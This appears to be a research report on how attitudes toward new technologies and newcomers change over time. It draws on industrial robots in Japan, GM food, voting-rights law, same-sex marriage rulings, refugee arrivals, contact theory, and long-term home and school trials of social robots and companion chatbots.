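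A popular explanation for Japan's acceptance of robots is religion. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits can inhabit natural and manufactured objects, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in the 1970s that robots could share in the nature of the Buddha. Some factories held Shinto ceremonies for new robots, and workers named machines after pop singers. On this view, Japanese workers could accept a robot as a colleague, while Western workers saw it as a rival or a monster.

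The economic explanation starts with Japan's labour market. The economy grew by about 10 percent a year in the 1960s, factories ran short of young workers, and the government allowed almost no immigration. Large companies also expected to employ their regular staff until retirement. If a robot took over a welder's task, the company retrained the welder and he kept his job and pay, whereas an American welder could lose his job.

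Comparison with other countries favours the economic account. On some counts from around 1980, Sweden had more robots per factory worker than Japan. Sweden was Lutheran rather than Shinto, but it had strong unions and public retraining programmes. In 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics, South Korea had 1,012 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, against 429 in Germany and 419 in Japan. South Korea has more Christians than Buddhists. Its lead probably owes a lot to its large electronics and car industries, which use many robots in every country.

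Changes over time also suggest that economic conditions explain the number of robots in Japanese factories better than religion does. That number peaked in the late 1990s and then fell for years. By then the economy had stagnated, labour was no longer scarce, and companies were moving production abroad, while Japan's religious traditions had not changed. Those traditions may still have affected how workers felt about the robots, as may stories of friendly robots such as Astro Boy, a comic-book hero since 1952.

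Industrial robots are the clearest example here of a constant cause, because employers bought them where and when they saved money. Job security also mattered, because it gave Japanese workers less to fear from robots. Even so, workers wanted a written assurance, and in 1983 Nissan promised its union that new technology would not lead to dismissals.

The first safety rules for industrial robots came after robots had killed workers. In 1979 a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to retrieve parts, and in 1981 another killed Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki plant in Japan. A jury ordered the manufacturer of the robot that killed Williams to pay his family $10 million. Japan required fences and special training from 1983, and an American industry standard followed in 1986. Nobody proposed treating the robot as the wrongdoer, as a medieval coroner's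 jury might have done. Fences remained standard for a generation, until manufacturers began selling lighter robots with sensors that let them work beside people.

### Sudden arrival

In these histories, technologies that arrived quickly did not reliably meet a hostile response. American farmers planted most of the early GM crops and American shoppers hardly reacted, while Europeans, who grew very few, reacted strongly. Cars had been on American streets for more than twenty years when Cincinnati voted on requiring speed governors for them. A technology can spread quickly without seeming abrupt if people don't notice it, and one that spreads slowly can still cause a crisis once its harm becomes visible.

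Europeans had less warning of GM food than Americans did, and fewer rules for it. Gaskell notes that European regulation was still in dispute when the imports arrived, and that little research had examined the health and environmental effects. People asked why GM food was being introduced so quickly. They also resented having no choice, since GM soya was in many products and the labels did not mention it.

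A tomato paste sold in Britain allows a rough check on Gaskell's view that people objected to the lack of choice. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's sold the paste from 1996, clearly labelled as genetically modified. Nettleton (1999) recalls that it sold briskly, in an angry article about the chain's later decision to drop all GM food. She concludes that campaigners never really wanted labels and would settle only for a ban. That may be true of the campaigners, but the shoppers who bought the paste had seen the label, and their willingness fits Gaskell's view. However, the paste was also cheaper than its rivals and went on sale before the worst of the publicity, so its sales cannot show what labels alone would have achieved.

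A company that introduces an AI agent can announce it and let customers ask for a human, or put it on the complaints line without telling them. Not telling them may go smoothly for years, as GM food did in the United States. If something then goes wrong, customers will learn about the agent and the harm at the same time, as many Europeans did with food after BSE.

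## Studies of human groups: what a new law or a sudden arrival does to attitudes

Historians of cars and GM food can rarely separate the effect of a law or a sudden arrival from everything else that was happening. Researchers who study relations between human groups sometimes can, because they have surveyed people shortly before and after a court ruling or an influx of refugees, and have run some randomized trials. This report uses their studies to compare social processes, such as how officials respond to a law they dislike, and not to compare the people studied with machines. Black voters, gay couples and refugees always had full moral status, whatever others thought of them, whereas nobody has shown that any AI system has moral status. A fall in prejudice against a human group therefore corrects an error, while growing sympathy for chatbots might be an error.

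### Voting rights on paper and in practice

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids the federal government and the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. For about a generation many Black men in the South voted despite fraud and violence, and Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. In 1898 the state adopted a constitution that required voters to show that they could read and write or that they owned property. It exempted men who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1867, along with their sons and grandsons, but almost no Black man in Louisiana qualified for the exemption. By 1900 the number of registered Black voters had fallen 96 percent, to 5,320.

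The wording of the amendment had not changed. The Supreme Court had accepted similar rules from Mississippi in 1898 because they did not mention race. At the time, companies were using the neighbouring Fourteenth Amendment with great success.

In Mississippi, about 6.7 percent of Black adults were registered to vote in early 1965. In the summer of 1964 some 17,000 Black residents had tried to register, but officials had accepted only about 1,600 of them. The Voting Rights Act of August 1965 suspended literacy tests in states like Mississippi, let federal examiners register voters, and required those states to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. By 1967 the registration rate had risen to 59.8 percent, according to the US Commission on Civil Rights.

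After 95 years of formal recognition, fewer than 7 in 100 Black adults were registered to vote. Two years of enforcement added about another 53 in every 100. The Act was not the only cause, because civil rights groups were also running registration drives. But judging by the 1964 figures, drives alone appear to have achieved little while local officials could refuse applicants.

Voter registration figures measure what officials did rather than public opinion, and many white Mississippians still opposed Black voting in 1967. Institutions became more accepting before the public did. The new voters then helped protect the change, because sheriffs and legislators began to need their support.

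### Perceived norms after a court ruling

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry in every state. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) asked whether the ruling changed people's own attitudes or only their idea of what others approve of (the perceived norm).

Tankard and Paluck first ran an experiment in which they told some participants that a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage was likely. Compared with the comparison group, these participants thought other Americans supported same-sex marriage more, and they supported it more themselves. Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real ruling. Perceived public support rose after the ruling, but personal attitudes towards same-sex marriage and gay people did not change. ABA Journal reports that liberals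 and conservatives changed their view of public support by similar amounts.

People who answer the same questions five times may try to stay consistent, which could hide a change of attitude. Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern in separate data that compared different people, so a wish to stay consistent probably doesn't explain it. Everyone in the country heard about the ruling at once, which leaves no unexposed group to compare with. News coverage of the celebrations may have affected perceptions as much as the ruling itself did. The experiment had a comparison group, but it tested the effect of a forecast rather than an actual ruling, and its effect on attitudes may have lasted only as long as the questionnaire.

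The Behavioral Scientist article *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports the same pattern from its writers' research on major Supreme Court decisions. People's personal opinions stay the same, but their perceptions of the norm change, sometimes dramatically.

A change in perceived norms can affect behavior even if attitudes stay the same, because people often act on what they think others will accept. For example, clerks who reject complaints made on behalf of chatbots because they fear ridicule might start accepting them after a court ruling, even if their views of chatbots haven't changed.

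### Backlash in the last fifteen states

Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) studied the same legal change over a longer period, using 12 years of answers from about a million visitors to Project Implicit, a website that measures bias. Visitors rate their feelings towards gay and straight people, then do a timed sorting task that measures how readily they associate each group with good or bad words. States legalized same-sex marriage at different times from 2004 onwards, so the researchers could compare each state's trend before and after its own date. A single national event could not easily explain a change that came at different times in different states.

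Antigay bias was already declining, and it declined roughly twice as fast after same-sex marriage became legal, according to Courthouse News. But in the 15 states where same-sex marriage became legal only through the Supreme Court's ruling, bias rose immediately afterward. Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, suggested in a McGill University statement (2019) that support in those states was still too low for a majority to accept the decision. He also acknowledged that cause and effect might run both ways, since states may have legalized same-sex marriage when local opinion was already changing quickly.

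Accounts of the study's results often contrast laws that people chose with a law imposed on them. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.*, for instance, says that bias fell more sharply where states passed legislation locally. But only about a dozen states had legalized same-sex marriage by a vote of their legislature or their citizens. In most of the others, judges had ordered it, as federal courts did in Idaho and Utah in 2014 over the objections of state officials. The comparison is therefore closer to one between states where legalization came early and states where it came last. The last 15 were mostly conservative, and any national event that pleased liberals that summer might have annoyed people there.

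Tankard and Paluck could have found no change in attitudes even though bias increased in the 15 states. Those states have roughly three in ten of the country's residents, so a national sample of 1,063 would include only about 300 people from them. A modest increase in bias among those 300 would hardly affect the overall average.

The political scientists Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay distinguish four ways opinion can respond to a change in marriage law. It can turn against the affected group (backlash), move in its favour (legitimacy), split further (polarization), or stay the same because the law only followed it (consensus). *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of research on sexual minority adults, describes these four responses and finds that most studies point to legitimacy.

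The response can also change over time. In Gallup's polls, national support for same-sex marriage rose from 60 percent in 2015 to 71 percent in 2023, so the early backlash did not stop the general trend. Among Republicans, support rose from 37 percent to 55 percent in 2021, then fell to 41 percent by 2025. Ofosu's data end in 2016, which is too early to show whether the rise in bias in the last 15 states was temporary or to detect the later decline in Republican support.

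### Two strangers on a railway platform

Ryan Enos, a political scientist at Harvard, ran one of the few randomized trials of how a newcomer's arrival affects attitudes. Green describes the design in *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters*. At each of nine stations in mostly white suburbs, Enos picked two rush-hour trains that left at about the same time and chose one at random. For ten working days, a pair of native Spanish speakers waited on the platform for that train. They did not know the study's purpose, and Enos gave them no instructions about talking to other passengers.

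Commuters had already answered three questions: whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, whether undocumented immigrants without a criminal record should be allowed to stay, and whether English should be the official language. A random half answered them again after three days, and the other half after ten. On all three questions, commuters who had shared a platform with the Spanish speakers gave more exclusionary answers than those who had not. The effect was weakest on the language question, perhaps because most people already wanted English to be official.

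Van Hoorn (2014), in *Significance of attitudinal experiments*, calculated effects of 0.33, 0.20 and 0.08 standard deviations on the three questions. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) With an effect of 0.33, the average exposed commuter would oppose immigration more strongly than about 63 percent of unexposed commuters. Van Hoorn considered such effects small and questioned how long they would last. Enos (2014), in *Reply to van Hoorn*, disagreed that the effects were small. The newcomers were two people who only waited for a train, so even a small effect is surprising.

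The decline between the third and the tenth day is the most important finding for a theory of fading shocks, but accounts of it disagree. Harvard Magazine's *Ryan Enos of Harvard explores how race-based reactions affect society* (2014) reports that the same passengers had become more liberal about immigration after ten days. But Green and The Journalist's Resource's *Testing exclusionary attitudes toward immigrants* both explain that different passengers answered at three days and at ten. The ten-day group, they report, was less exclusionary than the three-day group but still more so than commuters who had not met the Spanish speakers.

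The trial is good evidence that a small, sudden change can make people more hostile, but its sample is too small to be more than weak evidence that the hostility then fades. The data in Primer's *Trains*, a statistics lesson based on the trial, cover 115 commuters, of whom 51 were exposed. If about half of those 51 answered each time, the decline is a difference between two groups of roughly 25. The standard error of that difference is about √(1/25 + 1/25), or 0.28 standard deviations, so chance could easily produce a gap as large as the entire original effect. Adjusting for each person's first answers reduces the error, but probably not enough to show that the effect faded.

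An earlier study by Enos gives a reason to doubt that familiarity alone removes hostility. Between 2000 and 2004, Chicago demolished large public housing projects, and more than 25,000 Black residents had to move. According to Harvard Magazine, turnout among white voters who had lived nearby then fell by 12 to 15 percentage points, and their unusually high Republican vote fell to the level of white voters elsewhere. Enos concludes that these voters had been turning out because they felt threatened. Many had lived near the projects for years, far longer than ten days, and so had had time to get used to their neighbours. However, Chicago was heavily segregated, so they may have lived near the residents without knowing them. Enos also had to estimate how each racial group voted from totals for whole areas, which makes his figures less certain than a direct count.

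### The Greek islands and the national news

In 2015 more than 800,000 people crossed the Aegean Sea from Turkey to Greece, most of them refugees. About half a million landed on Lesbos, an island of some 86,000 residents. Other islands had similar economies but were slightly farther from the Turkish coast, and hardly anyone landed there.

Dominik Hangartner and colleagues (2019) treated the arrivals as a natural experiment and surveyed 2,070 islanders. They used each island's distance from Turkey to predict how many refugees it received, assuming that distance did not affect residents' views at that time in any other way. Islanders who had experienced mass arrivals were more hostile to refugees, other immigrants and Muslims, and more willing to take political action for stricter asylum rules. In a related study of the September 2015 election, the same team estimated that the arrivals raised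 the vote for Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, by 2 percentage points, or 44 percent of its average share.

Most of the refugees soon left for the mainland. Hangartner and colleagues infer that people can become lastingly hostile to newcomers without competing with them for jobs or living beside them for long. Their study is the best evidence here that an abrupt introduction can have lasting effects. But from March 2016, under an agreement between the European Union and Turkey, Greece kept new arrivals on the islands, and thousands waited in overcrowded camps, so some of the hostility may have lasted because its cause remained.

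Attitudes also seem to depend on whether the newcomers stay. The economist Andreas Steinmayr studied elections in Upper Austria during the same crisis. Support for the far right increased in places that refugees only passed through, but residents of places that housed refugees for longer became less inclined to vote for it. These residents had time to meet the refugees, and local volunteers and officials had usually prepared for their arrival.

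Hopkins (2010), in *Politicized Places*, suggests why sudden arrivals do not always cause hostility. He combined several kinds of American data, including twelve surveys from 1992 to 2009 that recorded where respondents lived. Opposition to immigrants was most likely when a community's immigrant population had risen quickly while national politicians and news media were presenting immigration as a threat.

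Hopkins argues that rapid local change raises opposition to immigration much more when immigration dominates the national news. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 percent of residents in a stable town want less immigration, compared with 32 percent in a town that has changed quickly. If immigration then dominates the national news, the share might rise to 33 percent in the stable town and 45 percent in the changing one. The effect of rapid change would have grown from 2 points to 12. People notice many changes around them without thinking of them as political, and national debate gives them a reason to connect a new shop sign with something they have heard on television.

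Immigrants choose where to live and may prefer towns with plenty of jobs, so this was not a randomized trial. But Hopkins's account fits the history of GM food, which arrived suddenly on both sides of the Atlantic and caused a crisis only where the news was already full of reports about unsafe food. His account also complicates the fading model, because the level opinion returns to depends partly on a national debate that can restart at any time.

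### Contact and its critics

In 1954 the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the contact hypothesis, which holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice if the groups meet as equals, share goals, cooperate, and have the support of authorities or custom. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp (2006) combined 713 independent samples from 515 studies and found that contact was typically associated with less prejudice, with an average correlation of about −0.21. Allport's conditions strengthened the relationship but were not necessary for it.

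Most of those studies surveyed people only once, so their results may reflect tolerant people seeking out more contact. Green notes that only a few of the hundreds of studies on reducing prejudice were randomized trials. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* adds that experimenters tend to measure outcomes immediately after an intervention, though a policymaker would want to know whether the effects last for months or years.

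Lowe (2025), in *Has intergroup contact delivered*, restricted his analysis to 41 experiments, with 39,623 participants in total, whose researchers had registered their main outcomes before collecting data and so could not choose the most flattering result afterwards. He found an average benefit of about 0.1 standard deviations, and experiments that met Allport's conditions did no better than the rest. Pettigrew and Tropp's correlation of −0.21 corresponds to roughly 0.43 standard deviations when it compares two groups of equal size. The average person with contact would then be less prejudiced than about 67 percent of people without it, compared with 54 percent using Lowe's estimate.

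Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contact Interventions are Effective at Reducing Prejudice* describes an analysis of 37 papers reporting experiments and concludes that contact reduces prejudice, although the size of the effect varies widely. Lowe's estimate is also positive, so the two differ mostly on how large the effect is. Lowe's estimate is the better guide because the rule on registered outcomes removes a known source of exaggeration.

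Surveys that follow the same people for years may not separate the effect of contact from the tendency of tolerant people to seek it. *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* (Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 31 datasets covering 33,348 people. Under the usual statistical model, contact appeared to improve attitudes, because people with more contact at one time had better attitudes at the next, after adjusting for their initial attitudes. But someone with a lasting taste for authority and conformity may both avoid immigrants and dislike them year after year, and this stable trait can show up in the model as an effect of contact.

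Friehs and colleagues therefore also used a model that compares each person with their own average, to test whether someone who has more contact than usual one year has better attitudes than usual the next. They found no overall effect. People who generally had more contact did generally have better attitudes, but a constant cause such as personality would produce the same pattern. The evidence against contact is also weak, since only about a quarter of the data came from samples large enough to detect the small effects typical of this field. Surveys a year apart might also miss brief effects, but Shulman, Meleady and colleagues, in *Fluctuations in Prejudice Do Not Track Fluctuations in Ordinary Contact*, found none at intervals of a day, a week or a month.

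Contact can also change how people behave without changing the attitudes they report. *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (Scacco and Warren, 2018) reports an experiment in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots. The researchers randomly assigned young Christian and Muslim men to computer classes that were either mixed or of one religion. After the course, men from the mixed classes were as prejudiced as the other men in surveys. But they discriminated significantly less against the other religion in games that let them give money to other players or destroy it.

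The benefits may also be limited to the people someone has met. In an earlier version of his analysis, which covered 34 experiments, Lowe found that contact improved behaviour and attitudes towards those people more than towards their group. Salma Mousa (2020) saw this in Iraq, where she randomly assigned Christian footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Christians in mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims months later, but not clearly more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city.

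### Which findings could apply to artificial agents

The findings on perceived norms transfer most easily, because they are about what people believe about one another. A nonpersonhood statute could persuade residents that most of their neighbours find concern for AI absurd, whether or not they do. It can have this effect only if many people hear about it, as they did with the marriage ruling, which was front-page news everywhere. Opinions on marriage had hardened over two decades of argument. Views on the moral status of chatbots are probably less settled, so a prominent ruling about AI might change attitudes as well as perceived norms.

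People can evade an unpopular law no matter who benefits from it. Louisiana got around the Fifteenth Amendment with rules that never mentioned race. If a legislature required a hearing before anyone deleted an AI agent, a developer could keep its files, never run them again and claim to have deleted nothing. Black Mississippians overcame evasion by organizing, risking their lives to register, and then voting. This approach is much harder to use for AI agents, because they would need people to do all this on their behalf, and those people would lose much less than the agents if they gave up.

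A distant court or government could provoke backlash whatever the subject of its decision, because people partly resent who is deciding. But opponents of AI personhood often distrust the companies that own the systems, whereas opponents of same-sex marriage objected to what a group of people wanted to do. The resentment might therefore have a different target, and a law that gave AI agents a few protections but also placed burdens on their owners might provoke less anger than one that relieved the owners of liability.

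Fear of immigrants includes fears about language, elections and who will live next door in twenty years. Delivery robots do not raise most of these fears, but they do raise others about jobs and crowded pavements. Like the two Spanish speakers, a single robot may still alarm people by leading them to expect more. Hopkins's interaction between local change and national news should also apply to robots, because it depends on how the news leads people to interpret the change. A company that launched its robots in similar towns at different times could test this by comparing complaints from months when AI dominated the national news with complaints from quieter months.

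The contact hypothesis relies most on shared humanity. Part of its appeal is that people who meet discover that they have similar worries, that each has something to lose, and that they can become friends. Developers design chatbots to be agreeable, so a pleasant conversation is poor evidence of what, if anything, a chatbot is like inside. A user and a chatbot also don't meet as equals if the user can close the window at any time. Familiarity alone may still make people less anxious around machines, and trials with robots can test this directly.

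Even where contact with an AI system creates goodwill, the research on humans suggests that little of it will spread to other systems. A woman who is fond of her companion chatbot may feel nothing for the agent that answers her bank's phone. But both could run on the same underlying model, so the line between the individual she has met and its group is less clear than it was for the footballers in Iraq.

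## Long-term trials: how people treat robots and chatbots once they are familiar

Since the early 2000s, researchers have left robots in schools and homes for weeks or months to see how people treat them once they are familiar. In most of these trials, people used the robot often at first and then much less. It is less clear whether they also came to like it less or stopped treating it as a companion.

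### Why a single session misleads

To measure a novelty effect, researchers have to observe the same people repeatedly until their behaviour settles. By one common standard, a study counts as long-term if the same users have more than three sessions with a robot across just three consecutive days. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) used this standard in its review of 120 studies from 2003 to 2023.

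Suppose a family uses a new robot for 40 minutes on the first day. Ten of those minutes are the steady use that will remain, and the other 30 come from novelty and shrink by a fifth each day, as in the fading model. Use on day d is then

10 + 30 × 0.8^(d−1) minutes.

Use averages 26.9 minutes a day over the first week, more than two and a half times the steady level. The average falls to 13.6 minutes in the second week and 10.2 in the fourth. On the third day, when a study could already count as long-term, 64 percent of the extra use above the steady level remains.

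Ranking machines by early use can also put them in the wrong order. If a second robot starts at 25 minutes and settles at 15, with the novelty fading at the same rate, its first-week average is 20.6 minutes. It looks less popular than the first robot, although the family will eventually use it 50% more.

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, a 2026 study of a navigation robot for blind people, summarizes research on large displays and virtual reality in which novelty effects were strongest just after a technology was introduced or changed. Outside trials, companies update chatbots often, so some users' responses to them may never settle.

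### Robots in schools and homes

In an early trial, the roboticist Takayuki Kanda and his team put two identical humanoid robots in the corridor of a Japanese primary school for two weeks. More than 200 first- and sixth-grade pupils could approach them and practise English. The children crowded around the robots in the first week, but most had lost interest by the second. Kanda's team thought the excitement had created expectations the robots could not meet.

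Pupils who spent more time with the robots in the second week improved more in English, but time spent in the first week made no difference. The early visits may have involved more crowding and less conversation than the later ones. Alternatively, the pupils who kept coming may have been the ones who wanted to learn English.

For their next trial, Kanda, Sato and colleagues designed a robot, Robovie, to hold children's interest for longer (*A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School for Long-Term Human-Robot Interaction*, 2007). It recognized the children from radio tags and called them by name, showed each child new behaviours over time, and confided "personal matters" to those who had spent longest with it. Robovie was in a classroom of 37 pupils for two months, and the team reported that it kept interacting with many of them and seemed to have made friends.

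Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009), in *Robots in the Wild*, describe Kanda's nine-week classroom trial less favourably, saying that the children interacted with Robovie less often and less playfully as time passed. Both descriptions could be accurate, since many children may have kept coming, but less often. The result is also harder to interpret because the designers wanted the robot to hold the children's interest after the novelty wore off, but had it gradually introduce new behaviours that kept it novel.

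Sung and her colleagues ran their own trial with a more useful machine. They gave Roomba robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta and visited each household five times: a week before delivery, on delivery, and about two weeks, two months and six months later. One household dropped out before the last visit, leaving 149 visits.

At first the researchers asked people to keep a diary or take photographs, but only one of the first four households kept any record. They then switched to a card listing 11 things people do with a Roomba, such as cleaning with it, naming it and dressing it up. Most households ticked "watch it for fun" after two weeks, but hardly any did after six months. One household ticked ten activities at two weeks and none at the end.

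Other households kept using the robot but stopped noticing it. One woman said she no longer kept track of when she ran it, just as she did not keep track of her refrigerator or microwave. If a survey asked people how much they think about their robot, she would give the same answer as someone who had stopped using it.

Ylva Fernaeus and colleagues (2010) lent Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur with no practical function, to six families for between two and ten months each. The families had been eager to borrow it but were much less enthusiastic in their later accounts. They expected it to work as a toy but also constantly compared it with a live pet, and it disappointed them as both. Six families are too few to establish a reliable rate of decline, but the study suggests that resembling an animal can make people like a machine less if it does not behave like one.

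In the largest of these home trials, a Dutch study called *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) placed 70 robots in homes for six months and asked people why they had refused or given up on them. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and has to do something they need if they are to keep using it. The Roomba met a need in many homes, while Pleo did not meet one in any.

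Song, Baba and colleagues (2024) kept a service robot in a bakery for six months and found that its product recommendations had long-term effects on at least some customers. But customers spend only a few minutes in a bakery, so the robot had to hold their attention for far less time than a household robot does.

### Use, liking and company

People who use a robot less do not necessarily like it less. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) collected people's evaluations of the robot at six points. Although use fell in the Dutch homes, these evaluations dropped at first and later rose. They compare the rise to the mere-exposure effect, a tendency to like things more as they become familiar.

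Part of such a rise could come from people leaving a trial. Suppose six of ten users rate a robot 5 out of 7 throughout and the other four rate it 2, so the average is 3.8. If those four stop answering questionnaires, the average rises to 5 even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can check for this by comparing early and late ratings from only the people who answered every time.

People's behaviour towards a robot can also differ from their stated opinion of it on the same day. *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* describes a wine-recommending robot placed in a small supermarket. The robot attracted people who had no intention of buying wine, and their behaviour suggested a very different opinion of it from the one in the surveys. The shop would have misjudged the robot if it had looked only at the crowd around it or only at the questionnaires.

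People can treat a machine as a social partner even when they use it very little. One of Sung's participants emailed the day after delivery to say she had renamed her Roomba from Andreas to Ricky, because he seemed "more like a Ricky". In Kanda's nine-week trial, the children put together a shared description of Robovie's personality towards the end, when they were playing with it less. So people can start to see a machine in social terms after the first excitement has passed.

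Familiarity can also change whom people think they are dealing with. *Interactive Humanoid Robots and Androids in Children's Lives* (Kanda, Nishio and colleagues, 2023) describes a case study in which children had daily conversations through an android that a person operated remotely. The children gradually adapted to the android and became aware of the operator's personality or presence. Similarly, someone who talks to a bank's chatbot every week might come to think they are dealing mainly with the bank.

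Designers can make social treatment last longer. In a study by Neerincx, Hindriks and colleagues, 46 children aged eight to ten had five sessions with a robot over two months. Children stayed interested longer in a robot that remembered earlier sessions and adapted to what each child liked, and they felt closer to it. The decline in interest depends partly on how a robot works, so results from machines that do not remember past sessions may not apply to chatbots that do.

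The trials recorded how people played, cleaned and talked with the machines, but not what moral consideration people thought the machines were owed. A child who thinks of Robovie as a friend may still see nothing wrong with switching it off, and a household may object to a guest kicking its Roomba even if nobody there ever gave it a name.

### Language-model robots and companion chatbots

Robovie and Pleo had small repertoires, which people may have exhausted. A robot that runs on a large language model can keep producing new sentences, which removes one reason for boredom, but it is still hard to say whether this prevents the decline. *RoboCafé in the Open*, a 2026 study of robots in a public café, notes that much of the research on robots in public places predates language-model conversation and that few studies follow the same people through repeated encounters.

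*Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes a home trial in which a fairly typical family used the robot less as the novelty wore off. The family kept up the main activities longer than extras such as jokes and dances, much as people kept using the Roomba to clean after they stopped watching it for fun. The extras had still helped the child connect with the robot and get into a routine. The parents gave occasional reminders, so the child did not initiate all of the remaining use.

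The researchers counted each hour in which someone actively used the robot, whether for one joke or a long activity. This count shows how much the robot had become part of the day, but conversations could have become shorter without changing it.

*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of work on language-model robots, still treats keeping people engaged after the novelty fades as unsolved. It warns that conversations become stale when the robot's model of its user does not keep up with the user's changing expectations. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends measuring participation daily over several months in homes for older people and regularly refreshing the robot's content. Refreshing the content may help residents, but it makes it harder to tell how they would use a robot that stayed the same.

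In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups were to spend at least ten minutes a day on their task for 21 days. Across the two groups, people completed it on an average of 6.7 days in the first week and 6.5 in the third.

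This nearly flat line is weak evidence about novelty, because the researchers paid participants a bonus for regular use and warned that anyone who did the task on fewer than four days a week might have to leave the study. A follow-up survey four weeks after the payments ended is more informative. Among the 65 people from each group who answered it, 14 of the chatbot users had carried on at all after the trial, compared with 40 of the word-game players. Six were still using the chatbot, and 26 were still playing the games.

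So voluntary use of a language-model chatbot can collapse too. The word games show that not every new daily phone habit does. But these participants had signed up for a paid study, and many might never have chosen a companion chatbot themselves. Those people may have stopped because using it felt like a chore, and the follow-up cannot distinguish that from a loss of novelty.

The trial also found an effect that researchers could have mistaken for a lasting one if they had stopped after two weeks. On days 7 and 14, the chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game group (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7). By day 21 there was no significant difference.

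People who had wanted company more at the start saw the chatbot as more humanlike throughout the three weeks, with correlations of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.38 on days 7, 14 and 21. Some participants also attributed mental states to the word games, but wanting company made no clear difference there. Whether someone sees a chatbot as humanlike therefore seems to depend partly on a need for company they already had, which may not fade as the chatbot becomes familiar.

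Earlier trials, which Guingrich and Graziano summarize, point in both directions:

- Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people hold seven short conversations with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, over three weeks. People came to like it less and told it less about themselves, and at the end they did not see it as a friend.
- Skjuve and colleagues followed 28 recent Replika users for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with the chatbot formed gradually.
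- Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to talk with a current chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day. Over five weeks they became more attached to it, but no more dependent on it.

The better results may reflect who took part and what they were asked to do, not only better technology. Skjuve's participants had chosen to use Replika, and Chandra's were told to discuss their lives and relationships, which would probably bring people closer to most listeners. The safest conclusion is that use still tends to fall among people who did not seek out a chatbot, while attachment can grow among those who did or who talk to it about themselves. Average use across the population could then fall even as a minority became more attached.

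### Novelty as information

Researchers usually want to remove the novelty effect from their data. One recommendation from 2005 was to let participants play with a robot for a while before recording. In *Reframing the Role of Novelty within Social HRI* (2019), the philosopher Catharina Smedegaard argues that this approach treats valuable information as noise. She develops the argument in *Novelty Knows No Boundaries* (2022).

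On her account, people experience something as novel when they can't make sense of it with what they already know. A new cup rarely seems novel, because everyone knows what cups are. A social robot does, because people tend to class it as both living and non-living, categories they normally keep apart. She calls this novelty radical because people must revise basic categories to make sense of the robot. They may experience it calmly, so strong excitement or fear is not a good measure of it.

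People need time to work out what a robot or chatbot is, and their early behaviour is part of how they do it. Some of their early interpretations will last and others will disappear, and Smedegaard points out that nobody can yet know which. If researchers discard data from the first weeks, they lose the period in which the lasting interpretations begin. Researchers may also influence the outcome. Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, finds that people often adjust their attitudes to justify what they have done. A participant asked to comfort a robot may therefore come to think that it needs comforting.

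She also concludes that if people are still deciding what robots are, their present behaviour is a poor guide to what they will want later. In that case, the fact that people treat robots as companions now would not show that designers should build them to be companions, though many assume it does.

She considers the objection that robots will spread so gradually that people will get used to them through media coverage and small improvements, without radical disruption. She replies that people are already responding to the idea of social robots, and that these responses may form the basis of later habits. This is a reason to study early responses, but it is not evidence that they last, and she presents no trial that follows people's first interpretations over time.

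Such a trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask each member of a household about robots in general before delivery, ask in the first week whether the robot seemed more like a pet or an appliance, and observe how that person treated it a year later. The first-week answers would count as information in her sense if they predicted later treatment better than the pre-delivery answers did. Without the pre-delivery answers, a person's lasting fondness for gadgets could look like the effect of a first impression.

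Whether data from the first weeks are noise also depends on what they are used for. A care home deciding whether to buy a robot needs to know how much residents will use it next year, and the early figures are a misleading guide to that. Someone studying how people reach a settled view of robots needs the early figures most.

### Volunteers, single machines and unchanged rules

People who dislike robots seldom volunteer to live with one. The families who took a Pleo had wanted to borrow it, and Sung's households got to keep their Roombas. All but two of her 48 participants had a college or graduate degree. Recruiting enthusiasts probably inflates early use, and it may also exaggerate the later decline, because enthusiasts start from a higher level of use. The trials are even less informative about people who meet a robot without having agreed to, such as a pedestrian who has to step around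 one.

The home trials also gave each household one robot while its neighbours had none, so families could not follow their neighbours' interest in robots or learn from them what counts as a normal way to treat one. In Kanda's first school trial, friends were present for 63 percent of the time that first-graders spent with the robot, and 72 percent for sixth-graders. If children go to a robot because their friends do, interest can spread through a class and collapse in the same way.

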